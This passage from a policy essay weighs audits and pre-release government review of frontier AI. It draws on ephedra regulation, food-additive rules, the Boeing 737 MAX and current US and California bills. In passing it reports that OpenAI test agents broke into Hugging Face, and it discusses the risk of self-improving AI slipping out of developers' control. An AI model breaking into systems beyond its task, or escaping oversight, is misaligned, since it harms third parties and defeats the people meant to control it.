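None of these arrangements appears to include anything like Gujarat's back-checks, in which a second team repeated part of the auditor's work and the results affected the auditor's pay. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They model it on the body that has overseen the auditors of US listed companies since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. As Duflo and colleagues point out, the US body can investigate and fine auditors, but listed companies still choose and pay them.

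If there are only a few audits a year, a regulator could have a second team redo part of each one. The second team might rerun a sample of tests, or interview different employees and compare their answers. It would need the same access as the first team, and developers would probably resist granting it.

### What industry says

Technology trade groups have generally opposed mandatory audits of AI. One of their main arguments is that audits are premature because nobody has agreed how to conduct them. This is a serious objection to the Illinois act, which requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards". Such standards exist for accounting but not for frontier AI evaluation. Brundage and colleagues themselves worry that audits could become a "checkbox exercise" and that the supply of good auditors might not grow fast enough. A bad audit can also do more harm than no audit,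 as it did to women who trusted the certificate on a PIP implant.

But evaluators are unlikely to develop good standards without doing audits. METR's reviews have improved Anthropic's reports even though no official standard exists. Illinois has until 2028 to write better guidance.

Companies also worry that auditors will leak their secrets. This risk is probably manageable, because companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors, possible buyers and security testers, as Brundage and colleagues point out.

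Another complaint is that state laws are multiplying. Levi and colleagues call them a "patchwork" and note that Illinois acted even though the Trump administration strongly opposed state regulation of AI developers. Developers could reasonably object to paying for several audits of the same facts. States could address this by accepting one another's audits, as long as they don't all settle for the weakest one.

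Gujarat's factory owners objected to the audit requirement for a different reason, asking the state's High Court to abolish it because the regulator wasn't following up on the reports. They lost, but their complaint had merit, even though their own auditors were reporting false figures. Officials gave the reports only a cursory review because they assumed the numbers were unreliable, and auditors had little reason to report more accurate numbers to officials who barely read them.

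## When should a regulator review a system before release?

Unless the law makes a favorable audit a condition of release, a developer can release a model that an auditor has found dangerous. The authorities then have to act after the release, with whatever evidence of harm they can gather. The FDA's struggle with ephedra, a herbal stimulant, shows that this can take a long time.

### Ephedra

Ephedra is a shrub that Chinese doctors have long used to treat asthma and colds. It contains ephedrine and related compounds, which raise the heart rate and blood pressure. In the 1990s American companies sold it in capsules for weight loss, energy and athletic performance, often mixed with caffeine. They sold about three billion servings in 1999, according to an industry survey. Because ephedra was already on the market when Congress passed the 1994 supplement law, sellers didn't have to show anyone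 that it was safe.

By the mid-1990s the FDA was receiving reports of heart attacks, strokes, seizures and deaths among users of products containing ephedrine compounds. In June 1997, after two meetings with outside advisers, it proposed to limit each serving to less than 8 mg of the compounds, ban mixtures with caffeine and other stimulants, and require a warning not to take the products for more than a week.

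The agency had more than 800 reports of harm, but they were weak evidence. Suppose ten million people take a supplement in a year, 1,000 would have had a stroke anyway, and the supplement causes another 300. The regulator might receive a few dozen reports of strokes, and nothing in them would show whether the supplement had caused any.

GAO reviewed the proposal in 1999. It agreed that the FDA had reason to worry, but found that the agency had based its dose limit on just 13 reports. In 2000 the FDA withdrew the limits on dose and duration.

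That year two toxicologists, Haller and Benowitz (2000), published a review of 140 later reports that the FDA had asked them to examine. They judged that ephedra had definitely or probably caused 31% of the cases and possibly caused another 31%. Ten of the people in those two groups died, and 13 suffered permanent disabilities.

Metabolife, the market leader, had better evidence but withheld it. In 1998 it assured the FDA that no customer had ever told it of a serious health problem caused by its product. In 2002, while under criminal investigation, it handed over more than 13,000 complaint records, among which GAO found 92 reports of heart attacks, strokes, seizures and deaths. The company had no legal duty to pass these on, but it was not allowed to lie about them, and its founder later pleaded guilty in a criminal case over what it had told the agency.

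The government commissioned the research organisation RAND to review the trials of ephedra and ephedrine. *Efficacy and Safety of Ephedra and Ephedrine for Weight Loss and Athletic Performance* (Shekelle, Hardy and colleagues, 2003) reported that people who took either substance lost about 0.9 kg a month more than those who took a placebo. Their odds of heart palpitations and of psychiatric or stomach symptoms were 2.2 to 3.6 times as high. In February 2003 Steve Bechler, a 23-year-old pitcher for the Baltimore Orioles, died of heatstroke after taking an ephedra product, and the medical examiner concluded that it had contributed to his death.

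The FDA announced a complete ban that December, and it took effect in April 2004, almost seven years after the first proposal.

Nutraceutical, a company that sold low-dose ephedra, then challenged the ban in court. Under the 1994 Act, the government must prove that a supplement presents a "significant or unreasonable risk" when people use it as the label directs. The FDA argued that a risk is unreasonable if it outweighs the benefit. In April 2005, a federal judge in Utah ruled for Nutraceutical. She held that weighing risks against benefits would in effect make sellers prove a benefit, and that the FDA hadn't shown that 10 mg a day or less was dangerous. An appeals court reversed her decision in August 2006. It held that Congress wanted the FDA to weigh risks against benefits, and that the agency's 133,000-page record justified the ban at any dose.

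The health secretary could have acted faster. The 1994 Act allows the secretary to declare a supplement an "imminent hazard", which immediately makes it illegal to sell, with a hearing to follow. No secretary used this power against ephedra. Officials who aren't sure they can prove a danger are probably just as unsure about declaring an emergency, so AI bills that depend on emergency powers may have the same problem.

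A review before sale might not have predicted the strokes. Even taken together, the trials that Shekelle and colleagues examined had too few participants to detect a harm that affects fewer than one person in a thousand. But while the risk of strokes was still unknown, a review would have required the seller to justify a stimulant that raised blood pressure in exchange for less than a kilogram of weight loss a month, and customers wouldn't have been taking it while the FDA collected reports.

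Congress fixed one part of the problem in December 2006, when it required supplement companies to send the FDA reports of serious harm within 15 business days. If Congress had imposed a similar duty in 1994, the FDA might have acted several years sooner.

### Notice without approval

US supplement companies do have to submit some evidence before sale if an ingredient is new, meaning that nobody marketed it in the United States before 15 October 1994. They must notify the FDA at least 75 days before selling the product and explain why the ingredient "will reasonably be expected to be safe". Unlike the notice for a claim such as "supports immunity", this one comes before the first sale and contains the evidence. The FDA can object, but the company doesn't need its approval and may go ahead if it hears nothing.

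The rule has a large gap because each company decides for itself whether its ingredient is new. Ingredients already used in food are also exempt. The FDA received fewer than 1,000 notices in the rule's first two decades, while tens of thousands of products came onto the market.

The law is weaker still for food ingredients. Since 1958 a new food additive has needed the FDA's approval unless qualified experts generally recognise it as safe. A company can convene its own experts, decide that its ingredient meets this test and start selling it without telling the FDA. *Conflicts of Interest in Approvals of Additives to Food Determined to Be Generally Recognized as Safe* (Neltner et al., 2013) examined 451 notices that companies had sent to the FDA voluntarily. An employee of the company had made the safety decision in 22% of them, and an employee of a consulting firm chosen by the company had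 made it in another 13%. In the rest, a panel chosen by the company or its consultant had made the decision.

In 2022 hundreds of people fell ill, and more than 130 went to hospital, after eating a lentil dish from the meal company Daily Harvest. The company blamed tara flour, which is made from the seeds of a South American tree. The FDA had no safety file on tara flour, and it took until 2024 to conclude that the flour was not "generally recognised as safe".

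Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, told the FDA in March 2025 to look at closing this route. In July 2026 the reform was still on the government's list of planned regulations, as a requirement that companies notify the FDA. Notification would give officials a list of ingredients and the reasoning behind each. Officials would still have to find time to read it, and companies could sell in the meantime unless the final rule prohibited it.

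### Shavell's four tests

Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) gives four tests for deciding when the state should set rules in advance and when it should let victims sue afterwards.

The first factor is whether the firm or the regulator knows more about the risk. A firm usually understands its own product better than a regulator does, and in that case it makes sense to let the firm choose its precautions and pay for the harm if they fail. But a regulator may know more if understanding the risk takes research that no single firm would pay for.

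The need for review before release also depends on whether the developer could pay for the harm its system might cause. Suppose a safeguard costs $40 million and halves a 1% chance of a $20 billion disaster. The safeguard is worth $100 million to society. But a developer worth $5 billion can't lose more than $5 billion, so the safeguard saves the developer only $25 million on average, and the developer won't buy it.

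Shavell's third test is whether the firm would escape being sued. It might if victims are scattered, the harm takes years to appear, or nobody can trace the harm to its source. If victims could identify the developer only half the time, the same safeguard would be worth $12.5 million to it.

The last test is administrative cost. Courts hear cases only when somebody is harmed, whereas a regulator has to examine safe products as well as dangerous ones.

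Shavell thought the first and last tests usually favour liability, and the other two favour regulation. He concluded that most serious risks call for both, so following the rules shouldn't automatically protect a firm from lawsuits.

For AI, it is worth adding two considerations, which are whether the harm can be undone and how quickly it arrives. Both affect how much damage a model does before someone stops it. A review is worth its cost if

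p × r × H > D

where p is the chance that the model is dangerous, r is the chance that the review catches this, H is the harm the model would otherwise do before the authorities stopped it, and D is the cost of the review and the delay. Suppose a month's delay costs $200 million and the review catches half of all dangerous models. If a dangerous model would do $20 billion of harm, the review is worthwhile when p is above 2%. If officials could switch the model off after only $1 billion of harm, p would have to be above 40%. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but they show why the speed of the response matters as much as the size of the danger.

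### Three AI cases

| | Routine update | Serious cyber or biological capability | Powerful model used only inside the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who knows more about the risk? | The developer | The developer knows the model; the government may know more about attackers and pathogens | The developer, by a wide margin |
| Could the firm pay for the harm? | Usually | Perhaps not | Perhaps not |
| Would it escape suit? | Sometimes | Often, because an attack is hard to trace to a model | Often, because victims may not know the model exists |
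| Administrative cost of review | High, because updates are frequent | Moderate, because few models qualify | High, because there is no release date to work towards |
| Can the harm be undone? | Usually, by restoring the old version | Often not | Often not |
| How fast would it arrive? | Usually slowly enough to respond | Possibly within hours | Possibly before the developer notices |

A routine update doesn't need a review before release. The developer knows what it changed and can usually reverse it within hours, and a regulator that had to examine every small adjustment would have little time for anything else. Lawsuits and fines are enough, provided the developer keeps its test records.

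It is hard to decide which changes count as routine. If the developer alone decides, it can avoid review just as a supplement maker can by calling its ingredient old. One solution is to count the computation spent on further training, as the July version of the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, does. Its threshold of 10^26 operations includes any "substantial modification" after the original training (Office of Rep. Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026). But a developer can also make a model more dangerous by loosening a filter or giving the model a new tool, which takes almost no computation. Changes of that kind should also lose the exemption.

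The case for review before release is much stronger for **a model with serious cyber or biological capability**. It could do more harm than its developer could pay for, and an attacker is unlikely to leave evidence of which model helped. The developer may also know less than the government about who might misuse it. Once people have downloaded the weights, no order can get them all back. A developer that hosts the model itself can still cut off access, but users would keep any weapon instructions they had already obtained.

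Very few models reach this level, so a regulator could review them all. The law should also require a review when a developer answers "we can't tell".

Delaying the release of a model that finds software flaws can also do harm. The model helps defenders repair those flaws, and attackers may be using another one while the public version waits for approval. A reviewer could allow a limited release to hospitals, banks and software companies first, then widen access once they have had time to fix the flaws the model finds.

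A powerful model used only inside the company does badly on nearly every test, and a rule triggered by release would not cover it. OpenAI was only testing the agents that broke into Hugging Face, and Hugging Face might never have known whom to sue if OpenAI had not later disclosed its role.

A regulator would therefore need some other trigger, such as the first time the developer lets a model above a set capability run with access to its own code and network. That is harder to police than a launch because it happens out of sight and developers improve models continuously, with no fixed completion date. A single review would soon be out of date, so officials or evaluators would have to work on site, or at least be able to monitor the company's models live.

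In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, advocacy groups including Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), Consumer Reports and Public Citizen called for models to be examined before developers deploy them "both internally and externally". They also want the government, not the companies, to set the standards.

### What review can cost

The most obvious drawback is delay. At Anthropic's recent pace of releases, a four-week review would take up between a third and almost half of the time a model is the company's newest. Officials could avoid some of this delay by working alongside the developer during its own tests instead of starting afterward.

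Bard, Google's chatbot, is a small example of how such delays arise. Google launched it in the United States and Britain in March 2023 and planned to launch it in the EU in June. No law required approval from Ireland's data protection authority, but the authority said that Google had not given it enough information, and Bard arrived in the EU in July with extra privacy controls. People in the EU waited about four months longer than Americans, partly because of the rules and partly because Google had not completed the paperwork.

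Expertise is a more serious constraint. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, lists the duties that one of the bills in Congress would give a single new office: writing rules on assessment reports, deciding what counts as a substantial modification, reviewing the bill's thresholds, reading confidential reports of incidents and catastrophic risk, licensing private evaluators and collecting fees. AI companies most want to hire the same people who could do this work well. Without them, the office would either approve whatever it received or take so long that Congress lost patience.

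Regulators can also come to serve the companies they oversee. Staff may hope for jobs in the industry or rely on it for all their information. When release requires approval, this capture can make review stricter rather than more lenient, since an established company may welcome a procedure that a new rival can't afford.

Boeing's 737 MAX is the best-known case of a review that had become a formality. American law requires the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to certify a new type of airliner before it carries passengers, but lets the agency delegate the work to the manufacturer's employees. These employees act on the FAA's behalf, but the manufacturer pays them. By late 2016 the FAA had delegated most of the certification work on the MAX to Boeing.

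The Boeing 737 MAX had new software, called MCAS, that could push the nose down by itself based on readings from a single sensor. Boeing made the software more powerful during development, but the FAA officials who decided what pilots needed to know did not learn of the change, and the manuals didn't mention the system. Faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing a total of 346 people.

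A House committee that investigated the crashes found that some Boeing employees acting for the FAA knew of important problems but did not pass them on. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39% of respondents in that role said they had felt undue pressure.

Delegation can be reasonable, because Boeing's engineers understood the aircraft better than the FAA did, which is Shavell's first test. But by certifying the MAX, the FAA told airlines that the government had checked it, when on the most important points the government had largely relied on Boeing. If Boeing had openly certified the aircraft itself, airlines would at least have known whose word they were trusting. Boeing had also presented the MAX as a version of an aircraft that the FAA first certified in the 1960s, so officials concentrated on the changes, and Boeing had considerable influence over how they understood them. AI developers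 will be tempted to do the same with every model they can describe as an update.

### Approval without a law

The US government already reviews some models before release, though Congress has never voted for this. Before OpenAI launched GPT-5.6, the government asked the company to start with a small group of partners. OpenAI's Sam Altman called this "bad news" and said the company had planned open access. Axios reported on 8 July 2026 that the administration had given OpenAI approval to go ahead. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that this made government approval a formal practice.

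The administration had used a stronger tool in June, when the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. The Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo's *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (2026) describes a letter in which two Democrats and two Republicans asked the department to disclose its legal authority, technical evaluations and criteria. Senators were still asking similar questions in August. In the Office of Sen. Gillibrand's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), they also asked which agencies and officials were making the decisions.

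A developer can't prepare for a review if nobody will answer these basic questions. Informal approval has most of the drawbacks of formal approval, including delay. It also lets officials favour a friendly company or punish a critic, and leaves the public with no published finding. A law could set a deadline, list the tests and let a court hear appeals. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a White House body called the SI Force has also told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December.

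### The bills in Congress

Hashim and colleagues compare three bills that would write government review into law. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department to set up a system of evaluations, and would let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. That is a marked change from September, when a draft by Senate negotiators combined a power to block models with an override of state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

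The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December, comes closest to the way the FDA treats drugs. Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model, and private independent verification organisations would do the testing. Schiff had explained his thinking in September in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026). He called "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions he had heard, and wanted a law requiring them in every company, not only in those that volunteer.

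Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before both internal and external use. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release. The bill would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Shavell recommended a similar combination of review for the dangers officials can foresee and lawsuits for the rest. Under the bill, a victim of the Hugging Face hack would have had a clear claim if it could find out whose agents were responsible.

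SAFE AI is also the only one of the three to deal directly with AI systems building better AI systems. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal testing body, require developers to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep "meaningful human oversight" of the work.

The bill exists only as a discussion draft. It is the only one with support from both parties, as one of its three sponsors, Celeste Maloy of Utah, is a Republican. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) quotes Maloy saying that companies should show "they've done their homework" before their systems are widely used.

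Most of its measures would begin only after 18 months. At its recent pace, Anthropic would release six to eight more models in that time. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but the evaluators who would supply the evidence for them would arrive later. Until then, the Secretary would be much like the health secretaries who never used their emergency power against ephedra. Congress could shorten the wait by sending a few evaluators to the leading companies right away and writing detailed standards later.

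The FRONTIER Act is the least demanding of the three, because it has no binding federal safety standards. Licensed private organisations would evaluate the systems. The original version, from July, had Republican sponsors who wanted uniform national rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, has since revised it. A regulator with the power to block a model but no standard to judge it by would probably use that power rarely, and when it did, the developer could challenge the decision in court.

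Both MONITOR and FRONTIER rely on private evaluators, so they need rules on who chooses and pays those evaluators. Without such rules, both could reproduce the weakness of Gujarat's pollution audits. SAFE AI avoids that problem but needs many more skilled officials.

Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes an older proposal that would have given the work to the Department of Energy instead. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, wanted the department, which runs the country's nuclear weapons laboratories, to test the most powerful models before they reached the market. Another bill does not regulate releases and deals only with emergencies. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to shut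 a model down under that bill.

### Amodei's plan and the charge of capture

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* in November 2026. Frontier developers would have to assess their risks, accept outside testing and have evaluators in their offices, and the government could block risky training. Amodei opposes a general pause, but under his plan a developer with a much stronger model would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one.

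The waiting period is the most original part because it covers internal use, which ordinary release rules don't. It would also give evaluators time to study a model before it changed the company's own research. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on itself. But if the developer decides which models are "much stronger", the waiting period becomes another form of self-certification.

Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture". The suspicion is reasonable because Anthropic already does much of what Amodei wants the law to require, so a mandate would burden it less than it would a rival that does little testing. A delay for everyone would also protect whichever developer is ahead.

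Anthropic's earlier lobbying gives some support to Sacks's view. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes a confidential draft the company had shown lawmakers by October. Under the draft, the government could have blocked a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm on the scale that SB 53 calls catastrophic. The draft would also have overridden some state AI laws. Developers could have paid their own evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the results, but evaluators would still have had an incentive to please developers in order to be hired again.

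Requiring harm to be "imminent" could prevent a regulator from acting on serious risks. A model that makes biological weapons easier to build may be dangerous for years before anyone can point to a particular attack, and the FDA could hardly have called ephedra's harm imminent for any one customer. The November plan includes the power to block risky training, which takes it considerably further than the October draft.

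Still, a company's interest in a rule doesn't make the rule wrong. Lawmakers can better answer Sacks's complaint by applying the law only to models above a capability threshold and having the state pay for the tests, so that it burdens small rivals as little as possible. His criticism would also carry more weight if the alternative were an open market, but under the administration he advises, the alternative has been private requests to delay a launch.

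### California's new bills

California's legislature opened its new session on 7 December 2026 with several bills that go beyond SB 53, the disclosure law it passed in 2025. The Assure Act would place outside auditors inside AI companies and let state officials stop the training of a model in an emergency, according to *California lawmakers introduce Assure Act to place auditors inside AI firms* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026), which summarises a Wall Street Journal report. It would also extend the state's rules to more companies and to model development, according to *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (Washenko, 2026). Covering development would fill a large gap in SB 53.

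The San Francisco Focal's *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026) describes Senator Josh Becker's Keeping Human Control of AI Act, which would require developers to publish a monthly report on how they use their computing power. If progress became fast enough to threaten security or a developer's control of its systems, the state could limit the use of AI in AI research or delay the internal deployment of a new model. Attorney General Rob Bonta, who is suing OpenAI over its safety claims, supports the Act. Senator Jerry McNerney has proposed a temporary pause on self-improving AI.

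| Proposal | Who examines the models | What the government could stop |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Any advanced model without approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies | A release that fails federal standards or looks too dangerous; anything covered by an emergency order |
| FRONTIER Act | Licensed private organisations | Dangerous models, though without binding federal safety standards |
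| Amodei's plan | Outside testers, and evaluators inside companies | Risky training |
| Assure Act (California) | Outside auditors inside companies | Training, in an emergency |
| Keeping Human Control of AI Act (California) | No new examiner; developers report their computing use | Some AI research, and internal deployment |

Only the MONITOR Act keeps a model off the market if the regulator does not act. Under the others, the government generally has to decide to intervene. That leaves it with more of the burden the FDA carried over ephedra, although evaluators inside the companies would give it far better evidence than the FDA had.

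Becker's bill would give its powers to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which decided that OpenAI didn't have to report the Hugging Face hack. If the office interpreted its new powers as narrowly, it would rarely delay a release.
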